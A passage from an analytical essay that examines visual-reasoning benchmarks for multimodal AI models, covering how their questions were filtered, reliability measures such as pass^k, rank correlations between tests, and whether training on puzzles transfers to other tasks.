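The scoring weakens this conclusion. An answer counted as correct only if it named every shared object and nothing else, while the single-image test asked about one object at a time. A model that judges each object correctly 84% of the time would get a list of six entirely right 35% of the time (0.84⁶), even if comparing scenes gave it no special trouble. The models' mistakes are better evidence. Models often named objects that were not there, and did so more when the scenes contained similar objects. Ross and colleagues suspect that the models rely partly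 on which objects tend to appear together in training images.

### VisReason

Models tested on VisReason, the benchmark from *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?*, were also weakest at comparing pictures. The benchmark, on which captions were a poor substitute for images, has 1,505 questions of ten types. Ten graduate students averaged 71.4% correct and Gemini 3 Pro, the best model, averaged 47.5%, with each question type weighted equally.

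| Type of question | People | Gemini 3 Pro | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting differences | 77.4% | 4.8% | 72.6 |
| Finding an object from clues | 81.7% | 44.2% | 37.5 |
| 3D space | 71.6% | 43.9% | 27.7 |
| Inductive | 80.6% | 53.1% | 27.5 |
| Deductive | 78.1% | 53.7% | 24.4 |
| Counting patterns | 66.9% | 50.0% | 16.9 |
| Sudoku | 45.6% | 30.0% | 15.6 |
| Combining clues | 74.8% | 68.5% | 6.3 |
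| Board games | 56.9% | 51.1% | 5.8 |
| Working out where a photo was taken | 80.0% | 76.0% | 4.0 |

No model found more than 5% of the differences between pictures. The answer format may be part of the reason. The solver has to mark each difference with a box, which counts only if the area it shares with the correct box is more than half of the total area the two boxes cover. If the correct box is 20 pixels square and the model's box is the same size but seven pixels too far to the right, the shared area is 13/27 of the total, or 48%, and the answer is marked wrong. A model could therefore detect that a cup handle has moved and still get no credit. The students placed their boxes with an annotation tool, which was probably easier than writing down coordinates, as the models had to.

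The box format can't be the whole explanation, though, because finding an object from clues also requires a box, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 44.2% on those questions. Without the questions about differences, the students would average 70.7% and Gemini 52.3%, so the difference questions account for about five points of the 24-point gap between them.

Much of VisReason resembles a symbolic puzzle test, although the paper presents it as a test of everyday visual reasoning. Its questions come from websites and from Chinese civil service exams, which also supplied some of the questions in VisualPuzzles, and its collectors gave priority to problems with diagrams. The researchers suggest keeping the 3D questions fresh with new civil service exams and engineering drawing exercises, which few people encounter in daily life.

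Some of the questions aren't easy for people either. The students solved fewer than half of the Sudokus and 57% of the board-game positions. These questions make the overall gap look smaller than it is on tasks that people find easy. Without them, the students would average 76% and Gemini 3 Pro 49%.

The students also had an advantage, because the researchers gave each one questions in their strong areas. A random group of people would probably score lower. Gemini 3 Pro ran at low reasoning effort to save money. It might have scored a little higher at high effort, since GPT-5-mini gained five points between the two settings. Neither effect is likely to close the 70-point gap on spotting differences.

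### WorldBench

Yin, Krishnakumar and colleagues (2026) built *WorldBench* by starting from pictures rather than tasks. Most benchmark builders choose tasks and then look for pictures that fit them, but the team thought this leaves out much of what a model might have to look at. They used a language model to help list 2,000 things that can appear in an image, from crabs and comedy shows to shopping-cart pages and supply-and-demand curves. They then found one image for each, mostly through search engines, and preferred busy scenes to close-ups of a single object.

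To check that this produced more variety, they showed 12 volunteers two panels of 100 random images from different benchmarks and asked which panel was more varied. WorldBench came out ahead of eight other benchmarks. They also measured variety automatically. A vision model converts each image into a long list of numbers, and the researchers calculate how much the images vary in each independent direction, λ₁, λ₂ and so on. The participation ratio combines these amounts:

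PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

The ratio is 10 if the images vary equally in ten directions and not at all in any other, and 1 if all the variation is in one direction. WorldBench usually ranked first or second, but the results depended on which vision model converted the images. MMBench, an older benchmark, ranked first with one vision model and fourth with another, so the volunteers' votes are better evidence.

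For each image, a person wrote a four-option question, tried it on several leading models, and revised it until at least one of them got it wrong. Of the 15 models in the final comparison, the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 64.0% (52% after correction for guessing), and the weakest scored 34.6%.

The strongest models did worse on photographs of ordinary things than on documents and screens. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 73.8% on documents, charts and tables and 71.4% on digital content such as web pages, but 60.7% on objects and 61.4% on scenes. GPT-5.4 at high effort similarly scored 67.3% on digital content and 53.8% on objects. This could mean that photographs are harder for models, or that question writers found it easier to invent difficult questions about photographs. Some weaker models showed the opposite pattern. GLM-4.6V, an open model, scored 47.8% on living things and 38.7% on digital content.

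Yin and colleagues report that models often miscounted objects or drew conclusions without looking closely at the image. They call the questions intuitive for humans, but they invited the question writers to add an explanation wherever a question needed substantial reasoning, so some of the questions must take people some thought. They also report no human score, so we can't tell how far Gemini's 64% is below what people would score.

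### What selection by model failure does to a score

A score on a test like WorldBench depends on why the models failed the questions when the test was built. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and the builders keep only the 100 it missed. Its initial score on the new test is therefore 0%. If they test it again, it could score anywhere from 0%, if it fails those questions every time, to about 90%, if its mistakes were random.

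A model that fails 100 of 1,000 questions and then retakes those 100 would score 0% if it fails the same questions every time. It would score about 90% if its mistakes were random slips with a 10% chance on each question, because the 100 questions would then be no harder for it than the other 900. Real models are somewhere in between. If a model could never solve 60 of the 100 and missed the other 40 through random slips, it would get about 38 right on the second attempt.

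The filter also distorts comparisons between models. A second model might also have scored 90% on the original 1,000 questions, but with mistakes unrelated to the first model's. It would score about 90% on the filtered test, far ahead of the first model, even though the two are equally good. A third model that shares the first one's weaknesses would do badly.

WorldBench lets us check how much the filter matters, because it lists the models used to test each batch of questions. These came from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot. No Anthropic or xAI model was on the list, yet Claude Opus 4.7 (53.7%) and Grok 4.2 (53.3%) scored about the same as GPT-5.4 at low effort (53.0%), which was. If the questions were only ones that particular models happened to get wrong, Claude and Grok would have scored much higher, so the questions must be hard for models in general.

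Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the models used to filter 542 of the questions and still came first, so the filter doesn't seem to have changed the ranking much. It does lower every score, however. The test would have been easier if someone had written one question about each picture and kept it regardless of how the models answered, so Gemini's 64.0% does not mean that it fails a third of the questions people would ordinarily ask about such pictures.

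### Humanity's Sixth Sense

VisReason and WorldBench tested models from 2025 and the first half of 2026. Humanity's Sixth Sense, which Scale AI and the AI company Elorian released in October 2026, tested stronger ones. Its 522 tasks use images or video, and Scale Labs, Scale AI's benchmarking site, describes it as a test of intuitive visual reasoning. Twenty people scored 93.1%, while GPT-6 Astra, the best model at launch, scored 53.6%.

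By October 22, Gemini 4 Argon had taken the lead with 55.4%. The top two scores each have a margin of error of about four points, so those two models are level. GPT-6.1 Sol came third with 46.6%. The two OpenAI models ran at their maximum effort setting and Argon at its high one, so a lack of thinking time probably doesn't explain the low scores. The best model is about 38 points behind people, who miss one question in 14.

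### Humanity's First Exam

Humanity's First Exam grew out of widely shared posts on X and Reddit that showed new models failing simple tasks. Kelly and colleagues expanded these posts into 500 trial questions. Many of the questions mixed several skills, so the team listed 23 single skills and wrote new questions that each test one of them. One shows some coffee mugs and asks how many of those in the foreground have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

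Each question had to be easy to explain and solvable without expertise, and a model's failure on it had to look absurd. Five models, ranging from GPT-5.5 to the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, tried each question four times, and at least one attempt also had to be wrong.

Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that at least three of four human raters answered each question correctly, and that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. If that average covers exactly the questions that passed this check, about 37% of them counted as easy even though one rater in four missed each of them.

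The researchers then wrote three close variations of each question, which made 136 families of four, or 544 prompts. Of these, 316 combine text with an image and 228 are text only (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). Google has published 112 prompts and keeps the other 432 private so that developers can't train models on them.

Most of the mistakes were perception errors, including misjudged positions, directions and paths (31% of all errors) and miscounted objects (23%). The test hardly covers inference about everyday situations. Only two of its 136 families cover cause and effect, four cover common sense and basic physics, and none covers analogies. The results therefore can't show whether models understand why people do things in everyday scenes, such as why somebody put an object in a particular place.

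### Right once or right every time

Five models got between 96% and 98% of the prompts right on a single try, with GPT-6.2 Astra the highest at 97.8%. Kelly and colleagues argue that such scores understate how unreliable the models are, and they also use stricter measures.

Let *p* be the probability that a model answers a particular question correctly on one try. Its pass@k for that question is the probability that at least one of *k* tries succeeds, and its pass^k is the probability that all of them do. If the tries are independent, then:

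pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^k

pass^k = *p*^k

A model that answers a question correctly 70% of the time has a 99% chance of being right at least once in four independent tries (pass@4), but only a 24% chance of being right all four times (pass^4). A test that allows retries can therefore make an unreliable model look almost perfect. A benchmark's pass@4 or pass^4 score is the average over its questions.

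Family pass^4, the exam's main score, requires a model to answer all four versions of a question correctly on all four tries, for 16 correct answers in total. The researchers ran each prompt six times and estimated the four-try score from those runs. The usual method is to take every possible set of four answers from the six and calculate the share of sets with no mistakes. Six answers give 15 such sets. If five of the six answers are correct, five of the sets contain no mistake, so the estimated pass^4 on that prompt is one third.

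The top five models averaged 85.8% on family pass^4, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%.

The paper also reports a "Family Reliability Gap", the difference between family pass@4 and family pass^4 (the strict score). The gap gives little information beyond the strict score, because family pass@4 counts a family if the model solves it at least once, and all 12 models in one comparison scored at least 98.5% on it. The gap is therefore almost the same as 100% minus the strict score. For GPT-6.2 Astra it is 7.6 points.

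The gap between the strict score (family pass^4) and the score for a single try implies that the top five models' errors must cluster on certain questions. If a model had a 97% chance of answering any prompt correctly and its errors were independent, it would get all 16 answers right 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The top five models did much better than that. A model that always answers 90 of every 100 families correctly, and gets the other ten right 70% of the time, also averages 97%, but its family pass^4 would be about 90%.

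GPT-6.2 Astra got 2.2% of its answers wrong and failed 7.6% of the families. A family fails if any answer in it is wrong, so all the errors fall in those families, where the model was wrong about 29% of the time. It may have been unreliable on all four versions of a question, or it may have failed one version nearly every time. Asking several times and taking the most common answer would help in the first case but not the second.

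Rojas warns that AI agents, which carry out long jobs without supervision, can fail most jobs with many steps even when the model is right 96% to 98% of the time. If errors were independent, a model with 97% accuracy would fail a 23-step job more often than not. If errors cluster, the model could complete much longer jobs that avoid its weak spots, but would fail short ones that depend on counting things in a picture. Researchers at Princeton also found a substantial gap in agents between pass@k (at least one of k attempts succeeds) and pass^k (all k succeed), and that reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months while accuracy rose steadily.

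### Why the scores on easy tasks differ so much

| Test | Questions | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisReason | 1,505 | 71.4% | 47.5% |
| WorldBench | 2,000 | none reported | 64.0% |
| Humanity's Sixth Sense | 522 | 93.1% | 55.4% |
| Humanity's First Exam, one try | 544 | 90.8% | 97.8% |

People found the last two tests about equally easy, yet the best model scored 38 points below them on Humanity's Sixth Sense and seven points above the raters on Humanity's First Exam. The comparison with the raters covers only single tries, because nobody has reported how often a person gets all 16 answers in a family right.

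GPT-6 Astra took both tests, so a difference between models doesn't explain the contrast. It scored 53.6% on Humanity's Sixth Sense and, under the strict rule, 73.9% on the vision questions of Humanity's First Exam. Its single-try accuracy must be at least as high as its strict score, so it did at least 20 points better on the First Exam's images.

The text-only questions don't explain GPT-6.2 Astra's high score either. On a single try, it got about 12 of the 544 prompts wrong, and even if all 12 had contained an image, it would have got 96% of the 316 image prompts right.

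A more likely reason is that the First Exam's filter was easy to pass. Five models made four tries each, and one mistake in the 20 tries was enough to keep a question. A question that all five models got right 95% of the time would still have a 64% chance of getting in, and one they got right 99% of the time would have an 18% chance. The test therefore contains questions that models almost always answer correctly. The models that lead the test in November are also newer than the ones used for the filtering, which took place in May and June 2026.

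The choice of skills to test may also have helped the models. Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions, but based them on failures that were already famous. Developers see the same viral posts about miscounted objects and misread signs as test makers do, and they can train models on similar tasks.

Each of their questions also tests a single skill, so a model has fewer chances to go wrong. A task that combines skills is harder even if each part is easy, because a model that gets each of five steps right 90% of the time will complete all five only 59% of the time. Humanity's Sixth Sense also includes video, which Humanity's First Exam does not, and video requires models to follow changes over time. But Rasheed and colleagues found that the best model scored only seven points below people on video in September 2026, so video alone is unlikely to explain a 38-point gap.

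None of the four tests uses the kind of random sample of people's visual tasks that Brunswik would have wanted. WorldBench and Humanity's First Exam searched for tasks that models fail, so their scores depend on how thorough the search was. Neither 64% nor 98% is an estimate of the share of ordinary visual tasks that a model can do.

Google is running a competition until December 15, with $50,000 in prizes, for everyday questions that current models still get wrong, and expects to use winning entries in future versions of Humanity's First Exam. If it does, the next version is likely to give lower scores, even to models that have not changed.

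## Do the three kinds of test rank models differently?

Papers that introduce a new kind of test often merge the claim that models score lower on it than on older tests with the claim that different models do well on it. Only the second claim, if true, would make the older tests misleading for choosing between models. If every model scored 25 points lower on the new test, their order would stay the same.

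Song and colleagues claim that strong performance on MMMU and MathVista does not transfer well to VisualPuzzles, but their evidence is mostly that models score lower on VisualPuzzles. OpenAI's o1 scored 78.2% on MMMU and 51.8% on VisualPuzzles, yet it ranked first on both among the 27 models they compare.

### Puzzles and everyday scenes

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. With *n* models, and *d* as the difference between a model's two ranks, the formula is

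ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Seven models appear in the results of both VisualPuzzles and MMR-Life, the everyday-scene test.

| Model | VisualPuzzles | MMR-Life | Ranks | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 57.0% | 50.5% | 1 and 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.5% | 56.9% | 2 and 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.3% | 45.1% | 3 and 3 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 42.3% | 40.2% | 4 and 5 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 41.3% | 44.8% | 5 and 4 | 1 |
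| QvQ-72B | 37.8% | 31.1% | 6 and 6 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 33.7% | 24.7% | 7 and 7 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/336, or about 0.93.

This near-perfect correlation partly reflects how unequal the models are in strength. Almost any working test will rank a small open model below the best commercial ones, and each such easy comparison raises the correlation. Without the two weakest models, the correlation drops to 0.80, a value that two unrelated rankings of five models would reach or exceed about one time in 15. For the top three models, it is 0.50.

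The coefficient also hides the fact that the two strongest models swapped places. o4-mini beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 7.5 points on the puzzles but lost to it by 6.4 points on the everyday scenes, and both gaps are too large to put down to chance. Part of the reversal may come from MMR-Life's wrong text options, which two OpenAI models helped to write and which may therefore have been especially likely to mislead o4-mini. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-72B also swapped places, but this means less because only one point separates them on VisualPuzzles.

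### Expert tests and puzzles

Song and colleagues list MMMU and VisualPuzzles scores for 27 models, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.95. They also give MathVista scores for 23 of these models.

| Pair of tests | Rank correlation (23 models) |
|---|---|
| MMMU and VisualPuzzles | 0.94 |
| MMMU and MathVista | 0.92 |
| MathVista and VisualPuzzles | 0.84 |

Results on the puzzles agree with results on MMMU about as closely as results on MathVista do. Song and colleagues describe MMMU and MathVista as emphasising both knowledge and reasoning, while the puzzles are meant to need little knowledge. This is evidence against a disconnect between tests that need knowledge and tests that don't.

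Individual models provide the best support for Song and colleagues. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, beat GPT-4o on MathVista (68.2% to 63.8%) but lost to it on VisualPuzzles (33.7% to 41.1%). Gemini 1.5 Pro was eleventh on MMMU and fourth on VisualPuzzles, while QvQ-72B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, was fifth on MMMU and ninth on VisualPuzzles. Among the eight models that scored above 68% on MMMU, the rank correlation between the two tests is only about 0.78, and most of the disagreement comes from QvQ-72B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

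Agreement between MMMU and MMR-Life is harder to judge because only five of the seven shared models have an MMMU score in the same list. The rank correlation for those five is 0.60, but four of them are within 2.7 points of one another on MMMU, too close to rank reliably. The same four are spread over 14 points on MMR-Life. QvQ-72B scored slightly higher than GPT-4o on MMMU but much lower on everyday scenes. It also scored lower on the puzzles, by a smaller margin.

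The ranking of the strongest models of late 2026 also depends on the test. GPT-6.2 Astra was 19 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 under the strict scoring of Humanity's First Exam, while Fable 5.2 leads Astra by 11 points in the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3. Neither result isolates one kind of reasoning, because many of the First Exam's questions have no image and the ARC games depend heavily on memory.

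### Why weak models make tests look alike

*Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used published results for more than 100 vision-language models to measure how much the choice of models affects the correlation between skills. It compared the models' rankings on each of the many skills that MMBench scores separately. Among the 50 weakest models, most pairs of skills had a rank correlation above 0.6. Among the 50 strongest, the correlations were clearly lower.

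Their explanation is that weak models are poor at everything, so an improvement in basic ability raises all their scores, while strong models already have the basics and differ in what they can do beyond them. Scores for recognising celebrities, which depends on knowledge, were much less correlated with scores for the other skills than most of those were with one another. Zhang and colleagues advise leaving very weak models out of such comparisons.

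They also compared how four mathematics benchmarks rank 37 models and found only moderate agreement. MathVista agreed least with the rest. Between 30% and 40% of its questions fall outside ordinary mathematics, such as general questions about photographs, and removing the general questions brought its ranking closer to the others. Two tests labelled as mathematics can therefore rank models differently because they contain different kinds of questions, so a difference between MathVista and a puzzle test may not reflect a difference between knowledge and reasoning.

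*DatBench* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.76 between scores on general visual questions, including MMMU-Pro, and scores on mathematical ones across 26 vision-language models. It attributes this to the abstract reasoning that both require, but some of the correlation could come from skill with text. Without the images, scores fell by only 13 points on mathematics and 15 on spatial reasoning, so a model with better language skills could score higher on both without better vision. *DatBench* also found trade-offs, with some models stronger at general reasoning and others at specialised visual tasks.

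A partial correlation separates overall strength from specific skills by comparing two scores after subtracting what a model's general level would predict for each. *Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) did this for 45 models, using a model's average on the remaining tasks as its general level. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.66 to 0.09. Once you know how good one of these models is overall, its score on one document task is almost no help in predicting its score on another.

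No such calculation covers MMMU, VisualPuzzles and MMR-Life together, and the seven models they share would be too few for one. But the document result shows that two tests can correlate at 0.93 across models of unequal strength and still show almost no agreement on how to rank two equally strong models.

### Agreement between types of reasoning

Correlations are easier to interpret within a benchmark than between benchmarks, because every model gets the same instructions and marking. Li and colleagues found that correlations between models' scores on different types of everyday question ranged from 0.97, for induction and analogy, to about 0.40, for induction and spatial questions. They conclude that induction and analogy both involve drawing general rules from concrete features, and that spatial skills are hard to learn from other kinds of task.

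The question format may explain some of the 0.97 correlation. Many analogical and inductive tasks ask which picture belongs with a set, for example another painting by the same artist or another leaf with the same disease. InternVL3.5-38B, an open model, scored 46.3% on abductive questions, about the same as GPT-4o, but only 15.7% on analogies and 5.6% on induction, where guessing would score 20%. Scores that far below chance probably reflect some trouble with the format, such as losing track of which picture belongs to which letter. This would lower both scores together and strengthen the correlation even if the tasks shared no reasoning.

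The 0.40 correlation is doubtful for a different reason. Nearly all the models scored below chance on spatial questions, and their scores had a standard deviation of only 3.4 points. On 255 questions, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. Much of the difference between models' spatial scores may therefore be noise, so we would expect a weak correlation even if spatial and inductive ability were closely related.

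The same problem affects VisualPuzzles, where correlations between reasoning categories ranged from 0.11 to 0.94. The 18 model versions in the main results all scored between 21% and 33% on inductive puzzles, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points. Random guessing would have given a standard deviation of about 3.0. These scores barely measure inductive ability, so we can't use them to judge whether it is separate from the other four kinds of reasoning.

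The high correlations are more reliable, but they could reflect the shared shortcuts that Song and colleagues warn about rather than a shared ability to reason.

### Is there one general factor?

*AI Cartography* (2026) describes two extreme views of what the scores on a leaderboard measure. Each benchmark could measure its own ability, unrelated to the rest, an assumption implicit in many leaderboards. Or a single general ability could lie behind all the scores. Psychologists have argued about the second possibility in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

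Researchers test this with factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain why scores rise and fall together. On text benchmarks, one factor usually dominates. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation in 156 language models' scores on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. In people, a single factor usually accounts for 40% to 60%.

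A strong general factor among models does not show that they have more general intelligence than people. As Krakauer points out, early models are bad at everything and late ones are good at everything, so a sample that mixes them will show a strong general factor whatever the benchmarks measure. Similarly, shoe size and reading ability are correlated among children aged five to twelve because both increase with age.

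In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) argues that the dominant factor in one large set of text-model results is mostly a proxy for model size. According to Zhu (2026), correcting for size in that data lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48, so size can't fully explain why the tests agree.

Because companies rarely publish the size of their leading models, *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) did a similar analysis for release date. It covered 12 benchmarks and 96 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. After correcting every score for date, the factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but with so few configurations the drop could be anywhere from zero to about 33 percentage points.

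Krakauer compared models from the same period instead. On four text benchmarks, the main component explained 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024 on. He reads the fall as a sign of growing specialisation, with some models better at long chains of reasoning and others at recalling facts. The evidence is very thin, because with four models the main component has to explain at least a third of the variation even if the scores are unrelated.

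These studies provide little direct evidence about images. MMMU-Pro was the only multimodal benchmark on the leaderboard Zhu used, and he left it out of the main analysis because too few of the other models had a score. The studies do show that a proper comparison of the three kinds of test needs models released at about the same time, and enough of them to tell a real difference in ranking from luck. Zhu recommends the same to buyers, because a ranking of models released months apart mostly reflects their release dates.

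### Does practice on puzzles carry over?

If a single ability lay behind all three kinds of test, training on one should raise scores on the others. Puzzles and games suit training because a program can generate any number of them and check every answer. *Game-RL* (2025) generates game data to try to improve vision-language models' general reasoning. *Vision-Zero* (2025) trains models by having them play strategic games against themselves, and *PuzzleCraft* (2025) trains them on puzzles in a planned order.

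A higher score on the game a model was trained on proves little. The model should also improve on different kinds of material, and by more than it could without the extra training, for instance by trying each question several times. Li and colleagues made this kind of comparison on MMR-Life. They compared three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL with versions that other researchers had already trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. None of the models had been trained on MMR-Life. They also had each original model answer every question eight times, then either took the most common answer or let a separate scoring model choose the best one.

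| Model size | Original score | Most common of eight | Best of eight | Reinforcement training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 24.68% | +3.17 | +4.86 | +3.55 |
| 32 billion | 28.61% | +1.96 | +2.36 | +1.68 |
| 72 billion | 40.21% | +0.12 | −0.41 | −0.53 |

The smallest model gained 3.55 points from training, about the same as it gained from answering eight times. Its score, corrected for guessing, rose from about 6% of questions solved to 10%. The largest model's average fell by 0.53 points, which is too little to distinguish from no change, but the trained version did 3.9 points better on deduction and 4.6 points worse on analogies.

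Li and colleagues suggest that both training and repeated attempts mainly help a model find correct lines of reasoning it could already produce. A large model finds them more often on the first try, so it has less to gain. The researchers also ask whether reinforcement training on small models merely fits them to particular datasets.

Their full results give that worry some support. Several groups have retrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with widely differing results on MMR-Life. MM-Eureka-Qwen-7B scored 29.6%, level with the best-of-eight method, while OpenVLThinker-7B scored 17.8%, almost seven points below the original model and worse than guessing. The training method evidently matters at least as much as whether a model has had reasoning training at all.

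None of these comparisons isolates the effect of training on puzzles. When researchers did train models on puzzles, the gains shrank quickly as the test puzzles became less like the training ones. Luo and colleagues' model, for example, improved enormously on the planning test it was trained for and hardly at all on VisuLogic. Everyday scenes are even less like the training puzzles, so gains there would require broader transfer.

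QvQ-72B allows a looser comparison, since Alibaba built it by giving an earlier model, Qwen2-VL-72B, more training in reasoning. In the scores that Song and colleagues list, QvQ beat its predecessor by 5.8 points on MMMU, 3.0 on VisualPuzzles and 0.9 on MathVista. Only the gain on MMMU is clearly larger than chance would produce.

### Do the scores predict anything in use?

Two tests can rank models identically and still both be poor predictors of how well the models help a radiologist or someone photographing a broken boiler. Checking this requires a measure of success outside the tests, such as the later job performance that personnel psychologists compare with applicants' test scores.

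Neither Song and colleagues nor Li and colleagues compared their scores with how well the models worked in practice. MMR-Life's claim to reflect real life is based on how its questions look and what they are about, and the study did not test whether the highest-scoring models were also the most useful to people with everyday problems. The case for MMMU is based on an analogy with college exams.

Zhu's study comes closest to such a check, but it covers only text. Four of its 12 benchmarks imitate paid work. In one of them, GDPval, judges compare models' output on professional tasks, and in another, models handle banking requests. Zhu predicted each model's score on one of these from its scores on the other 11 benchmarks. A simple average of the 11 accounted for 77% of the variation, and three factors used in place of the average accounted for 81%. That advantage disappeared with some other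 prediction methods.

So general test scores predict performance on tests that resemble work. This prediction is easier than it looks, because the 11 predictors include the other work-like benchmarks, and old models do badly on all of them. It also fails for some models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was the best model on WorldBench's everyday images but did much worse on GDPval than its other scores predicted.

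GDPval is still a benchmark, with tasks that people selected and wrote in advance. Zhu states that the results leave open whether the scores predict performance on natural professional tasks, judged independently of the benchmarks. Because the main analysis leaves out MMMU-Pro, even this indirect link doesn't extend to questions about images.

Checking directly whether scores on the three kinds of visual test predict success in use would be difficult, mainly because there are few comparable models. With ten models released at about the same time, the correlation between scores and success would have to reach about 0.63 before chance became an unlikely explanation. Ability tests for job applicants correlate much more weakly than that with job performance, and researchers can measure the correlation only because they have data on many thousands of people.
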